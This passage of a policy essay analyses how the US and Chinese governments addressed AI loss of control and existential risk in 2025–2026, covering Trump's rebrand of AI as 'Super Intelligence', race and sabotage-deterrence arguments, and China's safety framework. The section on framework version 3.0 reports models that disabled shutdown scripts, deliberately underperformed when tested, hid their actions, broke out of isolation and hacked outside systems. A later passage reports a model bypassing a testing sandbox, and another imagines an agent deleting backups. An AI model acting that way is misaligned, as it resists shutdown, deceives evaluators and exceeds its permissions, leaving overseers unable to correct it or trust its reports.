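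Trump also argued that the country was already protected. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. His argument has some merit, since ABC News reports that the government had temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, a much stronger measure than anything in Executive Order 14409. Trump took credit for having stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. But this protection depends on the president deciding to use his power, and Trump had just said that the danger did not exist.

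Vice President JD Vance was more careful. In February 2025 he had told the Paris AI summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) now quoted him as saying that it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging for regulation, and that this looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not explain what the companies stood to gain. His suspicion that regulation would secretly help them is also hard to reconcile with Trump's view that it would bankrupt them.

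Newspapers mostly reported Vance's remarks as a rejection. Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, reports that he told Americans they "should not be scared". But he also told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI". When asked about worries over its development and that weekend's calls for a pause, he said it was "something that we're concerned by". Unlike Trump, he accepted that there was something to regulate. He wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China, and thought Congress and the White House should agree on the rules.

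Trump kept to his position for the rest of September. On the 21st he mocked people who had predicted that everyone would be dead, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). On the 24th, before meeting Xi Jinping, he said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026), though the two leaders then agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Trump Handlers Cut Event* that Trump abruptly ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge him about the hoax claim.

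In mid-October, after ordering the executive branch to call AI "Super Intelligence", Trump said that it could sometimes become "too super" and that this was what people needed to watch, according to a translated quotation in *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT. The remark may have been only a joke about the new name, and in any case it gave no agency a task. Three weeks later he was praising the "riches" that AI would bring, as Porter reports in *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* (2026).

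### What Congress has proposed and passed

Congress has dealt with AI and catastrophe mainly through the annual defence act, which also put many of the National Security Commission on AI's ideas into law. In the 2025 act, Congress declared that AI must not weaken the principle that people carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the 2026 act, it told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, which will study systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI, and work out how the military should adopt and govern them. These provisions apply to the armed forces and place no requirements on AI developers.

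In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that would have required developers to get a license from a new review office in the Department of Commerce before releasing the most powerful models. The bill covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats. It lapsed two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would restore what Trump revoked and add the power to keep a model off the market. Developers above Biden's old threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to submit their models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and could not deploy a model without taking part. Breaking this rule would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would look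 for loss of control and for scheming, in which an AI system secretly works towards goals of its own.

Perrigo reported in September 2026 on an even stricter bill, which would ban superintelligence. Other proposals would help with the problem without regulating anyone. Frazier and Rozenshtein recommend the CREATE AI Act, which would make a shared research facility for universities permanent, and the AI Talent Act, which would bring more experts into government. They cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the shared facility. They put federal spending on AI research outside defence at about a tenth of the $32 billion a year that the national security commission had called for.

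By early December 2026 Congress had not required any developer of frontier models to test them, report on them or slow down. Any bill it has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. While Trump is in office, a law will therefore almost certainly need the agreement between Congress and the White House that Vance has called for.

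### Does Washington prepare for what it denies?

One reading of this record is that the administration rejects existential risk in words but prepares for parts of it in practice. Another is that it addresses only cyber and military threats, with any protection against loss of control a by-product. Most of the measures of 2026 fit both readings, because a well-patched network keeps out a rogue AI system as well as a foreign spy. Choosing between them requires looking for measures that would be pointless if AI always did what its makers and users wanted.

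President Biden's directives included two provisions on extreme risk. One listed evasion of human control among the dangers that required a model to be reported, and the other called for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own. President Trump revoked both, and his own order on frontier models has no similar provisions for private developers.

The government does prepare for the possibility that its own AI systems will not behave as intended. It requires an agency to be able to correct its AI and to fund research on steering it. The research programme in the Action Plan addresses the same possibility. Officials justify these measures by the need for dependable weapons and intelligence tools, which doesn't require believing that AI could cause human extinction. Still, methods for controlling a military model should mostly work on a commercial one, whatever the Pentagon's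 reasons for wanting them.

On the five-step scale, American policy on loss of control has therefore gone from binding rules for developers back to study, with a binding standard only for the AI that national security agencies use. The administration's stance later moved in the same direction. Trump already disliked regulation when he removed the reporting rule, twenty months before he called the danger a hoax in his September posts, so the posts cannot explain the policy.

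Part of the evidence is secret, so the more generous reading remains possible. The benchmark for frontier models is classified, and so is an annex that Trump ordered for NSPM-11. The published memorandum defines "AI incident response", including recovery from malfunctions, but never uses the term. Officials may have written rules for such incidents in the annex. Even if they did, the definition covers degraded performance and lost data, and a system that competently pursued the wrong goal would show neither.

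## What happens when a government adopts superintelligence as a goal?

Donald Trump dismisses the idea that AI could destroy humanity, but he describes AI as a race that only one country can win, which is a version of the singularity narrative. His administration has used the same framing in orders and plans, and since September 2026 it has called all AI "Super Intelligence". It is less clear whether the government is aiming for superintelligence in the usual sense.

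### The race argument, premise by premise

Supporters of a race argue that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a lead nobody can close, which they often call a "decisive strategic advantage". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects earlier descriptions of what this advantage might include, such as new weapons of mass destruction and billions of drones. In one of them, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

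The argument needs all of these premises:

1. Superintelligence arrives suddenly enough to leave other countries behind.
2. It can defeat a country that has nuclear weapons.
3. The winner's lead lasts.
4. The winner stays in control of its AI.
5. No rival wrecks the project before it succeeds.
6. The rivals could not agree to hold back together.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) questions whether superintelligence would shift the balance of power suddenly. If AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading country would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage. The argument for such an advantage holds only if superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons, a single development that shifts the balance at once.

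Defeating a nuclear power would also be hard. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that superintelligence would have to undermine the other country's ability to threaten retaliation. That could mean finding nearly every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or stopping the missiles in flight. Aschenbrenner thought the advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. But nobody could rehearse such an attack in full, so a president would have to risk whole cities on an AI system's prediction that it would work.

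The United States' monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, and Soviet spies helped to end it. Supporters of the race can reply that AI could give a more lasting lead because, unlike a bomb, it helps to build its own successor. In Toby Ord's growth equation, whether the lead lasts depends on *r*, which measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Suppose one country starts with a capability of 1 and its rival with 0.9. If *r* is 1, the rival stays 10% behind forever. If *r* is 2 (and the equation's constant, *k*, is 1), the leader reaches 10 after 0.9 years, when the rival is at 4.7, and 100 after 0.99 years, when the rival is at 8.3. If *r* is below 1, the rival gradually closes the gap in percentage terms. These results assume that the rival never copies or steals from the leader.

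An AI able to overpower a nuclear-armed state would also be hard for its own makers to defeat, and if humanity lost control of it, it would hardly matter which country had built it first. *The Manhattan Trap* accepts the assumptions behind the race for the sake of argument and concludes that they would make racing extremely dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race, a danger it considers less familiar than the military ones.

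Rivals who believe superintelligence is worth racing for also have a strong reason to attack the leading country before it succeeds, so a more convincing case for racing makes them less likely to let it finish.

Whether an agreement could work depends on what each side prefers. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 points to a country, mutual restraint 60 and loss of control minus 100. (The numbers are invented.) If *c* is the chance of losing control, a country that races while its rival holds back can expect

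$$100(1 - c) - 100c = 100 - 200c$$

points, which beats restraint only if *c* is below 20%. Below that level, each side is tempted to cheat and somebody has to enforce the agreement. Above it, both would rather hold back as long as they can check that the other is doing the same. A president who considers the danger a hoax in effect sets *c* at zero, and then racing looks better than restraint.

### From a Manhattan Project for AGI to the Genesis Mission

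In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Congress had created the commission to monitor the security effects of trade with China. The commissioners' definition of AGI included surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence. They also asked for multi-year government contracts with AI and data-centre companies.

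The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model, since it shows that a government can keep racing after it learns that its rival is not. Scientists urged the United States to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would build one. By late 1944, an American intelligence mission had found that Germany was nowhere near success, but the work continued.

Congress did not set up the programme, but it later instructed the Pentagon to form a committee to study AGI, which was a much smaller step.

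Trump made leadership in AI official policy without mentioning AGI. His January 2025 order aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes a phrase from the AI Action Plan that followed in July, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as the stated goal of US policy. Dominance has no end point comparable to the Manhattan Project's bomb or Apollo's moon landing, because a country that has it must keep competing to hold on to it.

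The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched on 24 November 2025, comes closest to the commission's proposal. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* reprints his opening claim that America is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI. He compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called it the largest marshalling of federal scientific resources since Apollo.

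The Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific discovery, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy is to combine federal computing resources in a single AI platform for scientific research, including experiments that AI runs with little human help. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* notes that parts of the mission resemble a programme the department launched under Biden in 2024.

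The comparison with Apollo also fails on funding. NASA received more than 4% of federal spending at its peak in the 1960s. The same share today would be about $280 billion a year, more than five times the Department of Energy's budget. A president cannot provide that much money by executive order.

### How artificial intelligence became "Super Intelligence"

Hendrix recounts that Trump complained about the word "artificial" when he launched the Action Plan in July 2025, and suggested "supreme intelligence" that December. On 19 September 2026, days after his posts about the AI hoax, Trump began asking his followers on Truth Social to choose a new name for AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes against "superior intelligence", which had won at least one of the other polls.

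Trump announced the change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reports that he said "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to encourage super intelligence, "not rein it in". *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes him telling the assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". He later added that there would probably be no second place. The State Department promptly instructed American diplomats to change every reference to AI in their documents.

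Trump signed the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, and must not acknowledge the old terms where the rule applies. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

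*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the order uses “Super Intelligence” (SI) for whatever federal law already defines as AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition includes spam filters. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI, but only Congress can enact them.

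On the day of the order, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, was already calling data centres "super intelligence factories", and Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXSI. Other companies were less committed. Some of their representatives told Lawler they planned to use "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others did not expect the term to spread further.

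Officials have mostly complied, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found on 6 December that departments still mixed "AI" and "Super Intelligence". The State Department calls Pax Silica, an initiative on the AI supply chain, its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced Genesis Mission awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names. In November, when all flights in the country were grounded, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. He replied, "We call it 'SI' around here", possibly as a joke.

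Some politicians refused to replace "AI" with "SI". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model at or near superintelligence. By then, Trump had called people who kept using the old term "the enemy".

### Is the new name branding, or does it blur a warning?

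Lawler regards the name as part of an effort to win back a hostile public. Political and technology leaders feared that opposition to AI and data centres would delay development, and "super intelligence" conveys the technology's promise without its bad associations. Trump also offered his followers "superior", "supreme" and "extreme" intelligence, which supports this reading because it suggests he wanted an impressive adjective rather than a particular technical concept. The effort has not won over the public. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% thought "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

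Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) argues that the change affects more than the name. "Superintelligence" already had a meaning, and people disagree about whether superintelligent machines would bring utopia or doom. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey says the practical problem is that organisations must now manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in all.

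The confusion could be serious for policy on extreme risks. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would cover spam filters. Lawmakers can avoid this by defining the word in the bill, as they normally do. This is harder for diplomats, because international declarations often leave terms undefined. If the G20 promised to keep "super intelligence" under human control, the US government could read this as a promise about all software of a certain kind, while the British government could read it as a promise about machines that don't exist yet.

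Sinha argues that talk of superintelligent entities escaping their makers and utopian promises both give people a false picture of statistical software and misdirect regulation. She is right that metaphors can mislead, but loss of control remains a usable idea, because asking whether people can still correct or stop a system doesn't require a theory of machine minds.

Trump probably changed the name for branding, and blurring the distinction between AI and superintelligence looks like a side effect. The blurring has done limited damage so far because the statutes still say "artificial intelligence". The damage would grow if Congress defined Super Intelligence to cover all AI, because the law would then need another word for the systems that people fear most.

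The order also weakens the impression that the United States has adopted superintelligence as a goal. Under the official definition, Trump's new slogan means the same as the one he used to post, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", so his government has adopted the race for AI under the name of a more ambitious goal.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different way to deal with rivals. They expect a superpower to feel threatened by another country's project because the rival could lose control of a powerful AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to disable threatening projects rather than wait, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

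*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage might escalate from cyber-attacks or corrupting a rival's models to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. Ideally, the threat alone would deter countries from pursuing provocative projects. One precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it.

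Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. In one of their scenarios, the American project escapes sabotage and stays under control but produces no superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet China treats the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues consider extreme escalation the typical outcome of such a project and human extinction the worst foreseeable outcome.

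*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that this kind of deterrence requires each side to see what the other is doing and be able to stop it. The first condition may be harder to meet. Satellites can easily find a data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are running AI for customers or using AI to design more advanced systems. If Britain's AI Security Institute is right that a sharp acceleration in AI progress may become clear only once it is under way, a state considering sabotage would have to act on weak evidence or risk acting too late.

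MAIM also depends on what leaders believe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that it works only if the main players already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to understand it. Trump's view of extinction need not be an obstacle, since a leader who thinks the winner takes everything has reason to fear a rival's project. But he would also have to believe that China might attack American data centres in response to an American project, and hold back because of it.

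Even a working standoff would probably be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous system will need less hardware, so saboteurs will find the system harder to locate. *Against racing to AGI* raises the further worry that years of deterrence could make AI itself less safe, because each country would want systems that strongly favour its own side and police its rivals.

The most obvious danger is that sabotage could lead to war, possibly a nuclear one. *Against racing to AGI* accepts this as a substantial drawback but replies that an unrestrained race raises the same risk. That is a fair reason to prefer MAIM to racing, but not to a verified agreement, which would slow development without anyone threatening a data centre. The case for MAIM gives stronger grounds for expecting a race to go badly than for relying on threats of sabotage to keep the peace.

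### Do other governments aim for AGI or superintelligence?

Governments more often aim to lead in AI, or to have their own models, than to build AGI. British ministers have not made building superintelligence a goal. South Korea was more explicit in 2025, when its science ministry announced plans for a research programme worth about a trillion won (roughly $700 million), but the programme is aimed at AGI, which falls short of superintelligence.

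The Chinese case matters most to the American argument, and it depends partly on how one phrase is translated. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing risks. The phrase can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. American officials can cite the statement as evidence that China has joined the race if they use the first translation, but it is much weaker evidence under the second.

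## How does China's government deal with loss of control and human survival?

Official bodies in China have warned since 2024 that AI might one day compete with people for control, and President Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control in July 2026. But when American researchers warned that September that AI could kill everyone, the Chinese government dismissed some of the talk as fearmongering. Chinese texts on the subject range from a speech by Xi to tabloid articles, so they don't all carry the same authority.

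### Three versions of one framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the most detailed official account of the danger. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and has published a new version every September since 2024. China's 2017 AI plan contained no such account.

| Version | What the committee wrote about loss of control |
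|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden "leap" in intelligence might come first; new principle of "preventing loss of control" |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend"; some models have resisted shutdown and misled testers |

In 2024 the committee wrote only that nobody could rule out a future in which AI competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). It did little to develop the idea. None of the four principles in the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2025) concerns loss of control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places the scenario at the extreme end of a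 list of indirect effects that also includes lost jobs and students who rely too much on AI. The article describes the first version as more like a "declaration".

The leap the committee added to the scenario in 2025 makes it harder to manage, because warning signs might come too late. The committee also added a fifth principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". In a commentary on the regulator's website, an expert explained that this principle guards against risks to human survival and development. A researcher named Wang told China Daily much the same, and said the higher aim was to protect national security, social stability and the long-term continuity of humankind. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the committee called for more agreement on dealing with loss of control together.

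The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It leaves open whether the technology will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, and calls for vigilance.

They also give examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. Others detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a better result. Models also broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and hacked into real outside systems. The drafters name no company, but the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents two months earlier. None of these cases requires self-awareness, which the committee had included in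 its 2024 scenario. A model that disables its shutdown script may be doing so only to finish its task.

The document lists threats to human survival and development among the risks that need prompt action, along with threats to national security, the public interest and people's legal rights. It also calls for research towards common rules for catastrophic AI risks. But the same paragraph makes innovation in AI the first priority and says regulators should leave developers room for mistakes.

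### What the framework obliges anyone to do

Companies do not have to follow the framework. A presenter on the state broadcaster CCTV described version 3.0 as guidance, not mandatory law, in an interview reprinted by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The guest, law scholar Wen Yuheng, replied that regulators could still use it to judge companies, and that companies that followed it would gain their customers' trust.

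In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call the 2025 version a standards roadmap and describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body. The risks TC260 lists are therefore a reasonable guide to the standards it will write next.

An earlier TC260 document shows how such guidance can become a requirement in practice. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the Chinese public. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on how to carry out the assessment, including a list of 31 risks to check. A company that ignored the document was unlikely to get approval, even though it was not a law. The list does not include loss of control. Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot writes, such as calls to overthrow the state or insults to ethnic groups.

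The Chinese state therefore already has a way to keep a model off the market, but built it mainly to control speech. If TC260 added a self-replication test to the assessment, a model would have to pass a check for loss of control before release. Until TC260 or another body adds one, developers can skip such tests without breaking any rule in the framework.

### The guidelines on AI agents

The internet regulator moved towards requirements in May 2026, when it and other bodies jointly issued guidelines on AI agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system weaknesses. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

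Developers can put the 2025 principle of preventing loss of control into practice with ordinary engineering measures. For example, an agent told to cut a company's storage costs might start deleting backups. To discover the problem, the company needs a record of what the agent does. To intervene, someone must be able to pause the agent, and to block it, the company must withdraw its passwords and permissions. To recover, the company needs a copy of the backups that the agent could not reach.

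The committee then took up the same subject in version 3.0. It made loss of control over agents' behaviour the leading example under the fifth principle and added an appendix on managing agents' risks.

It is unclear when a developer has broken the guidelines' duty to improve, so a regulator would find it hard to punish anyone. The user's final say protects people only if somebody is watching, as the July attack showed. Under Chinese standards, developers may hire outside assessors, and outside researchers are expected to test open models. But unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

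The guidelines put China at step 4 of the five-step scale (a body with a mandate) on loss of control, or at step 5 (binding rules) if regulators enforce them.

### Xi, the state planner and *Qiushi*

Xi Jinping's statements matter most in the Chinese system because ministries and local governments write their plans to match them. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him calling on people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI collected such statements to show that China would cooperate on the problem, so its selection is one-sided, but the quotations are useful.

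Xi also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 repeated this list almost word for word in its fifth principle two months later. Xi had used much the same list at a Politburo study session in April 2025, so the speech restated an existing position on a more prominent occasion. TC260 has so far issued guidance based on the speech, but officials still have to write rules.

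On 3 November, the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Those standards could cover the period before release. The commission is a powerful ministry that guides investment across the economy, but only the legislature can pass a law. The timetable also calls for caution, because China's cabinet put a draft AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and no draft reached the legislature. In August 2026, a senior Foreign Ministry official still spoke only of accelerating research into broader legislation.

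A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. The warning about an intelligence explosion repeats an argument I. J. Good made in 1965. The Communist Party's Central Committee uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to officials, who read it to learn which ideas the leadership approves of. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

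Whether the essay signals a change of policy depends partly on how one reads party journals. *Qiushi* often opens with a text by Xi, which officials treat as an instruction. Essays by other writers show that the editors consider a view acceptable, and sometimes that the leadership wants officials to get used to it, but they do not assign work to any ministry.

The case for a real change is that texts at several levels of the system moved in the same direction within five months. Xi spoke about loss of control, TC260 described self-accelerating AI as a present trend, the planning agency promised faster legislation, and *Qiushi* connected an intelligence explosion with human survival.

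A sceptic could argue that the policy changed earlier, or has not changed yet. Human survival already appeared in the official commentary on the framework in 2025, so the essay mainly moved an existing idea to a more prominent place. The essay's title is also about global governance, where China wants to lead, and a grave danger is a good argument for a new international body. Because the essay fits both readings, the law and standards that the planning agency promised will be better evidence. They could require Chinese developers to test for loss of control before release, at some cost to them.

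### "Fearmongering" and foreign models

Chinese readers heard about the American warnings of September 2026 almost immediately. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a Global Times report of 10 September, headlined "Doomsday Warning", about three Anthropic researchers who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade.

The reaction turned hostile once Dario Amodei called for slower development. According to a Straits Times headline, the Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls as a "Cold War" tactic. The Global Times, a nationalist tabloid owned by the party's main newspaper, often expresses official irritation more bluntly than a ministry would, but it doesn't set policy. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back.

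The American argument gave grounds for this suspicion. In the CCTV interview, the presenter said that American executives who wanted a slowdown had also described a Chinese lead in AI as a risk to US national security. Wen called this one-sided and said China's progress was not necessarily connected to America's security. He did not discuss whether AI might escape control. Doubts about Amodei's motives don't settle that question, because a company can have selfish reasons for giving a true warning.

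Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, oversees China's civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence services. In an essay published on 13 September, the day after Amodei's call, he wrote that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), he worried most that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" would damage social stability. Cyber threats to sensitive data came second, and he did not mention human extinction.

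A minister whose job is to catch foreign spies will look for foreign threats, so the essay is weak evidence of what the rest of the government thinks. It shows that Chinese officials have several fears about AI, and that human survival is not every official's main concern. TC260 published version 3.0 the next day, which includes the passages on survival and self-improvement.

### How Beijing can hold both positions

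China's own standards committee says that AI might escape control. The government can reject a rival's proposed remedy without contradicting that view.

The effect of an AI slowdown on China depends on who joins it. If China is one year behind the United States and both stop for two years, China will still be a year behind. If only the United States stops, China will overtake it. Trump had this unilateral case in mind when he argued that only China would gain from a slowdown. Beijing fears something closer to a joint stop, with American chip controls still in force. Both can be right that some version of the proposal would hurt them.

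Some people in Chinese industry also doubt that their own models are advanced enough to be dangerous. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Waiting to feel the risks is a poor plan if the danger arrives in a sudden leap, as TC260 has warned since 2025. The doubts also underestimate current Chinese systems. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, or sealed testing environment, belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke adds that a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, called agents' behaviour potentially "untrustworthy". She also cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China is further along in recursive self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese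 researchers use other words for it.

The two positions are easier to combine because "secure and controllable" has long had two meanings in Chinese technology policy: foreigners cannot cut off or spy on a system, and the system does what its operators want. TC260's version 3.0 also uses security in this broad sense, listing other countries' export controls among the security risks of AI. The party puts order first, and AI controlled by Washington is as unwelcome to it as AI that nobody controls. An official can therefore argue for both more Chinese chips and more research on shutdown mechanisms as ways to keep AI controllable.

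China also has its own remedy, international rules made in bodies where it has influence. TC260 calls for a global framework through forums such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes. China's rejection of Amodei's proposal is consistent with its call for global governance, and the combination lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power.

The conflict is sharper over open models. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, which lets anyone run and change them. The companies argue that this helps defenders, and Hugging Face gave them a good example when it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. TC260 itself points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair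 every copy, though it also criticises closed models because outsiders can't inspect their rules. If loss of control is a danger to human survival, publishing ever more capable models is hard to defend, and Beijing has not explained at what level of capability it would stop.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The US and China first agreed to talk about AI incidents during Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to a White House fact sheet, they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement with few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

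Neither government explained what would count as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security. An escaped model might not look like such a threat in its first hours. A channel also works only if both sides answer it, and Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which is roughly what China wants from it.

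Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The American side gave three accounts of what they had agreed on AI:

- Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
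- At the White House the next day, he said that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which quoted him in Russian.
- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC, also on 20 November, that both leaders wanted a human involved before any "major military operation", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

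*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase he had used in July. The only agreement it reports is a plan for the relationship as a whole. It mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement.

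The White House announced in September that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence". But in Xinhua's account, Trump uses that term while Xi still speaks of artificial intelligence.

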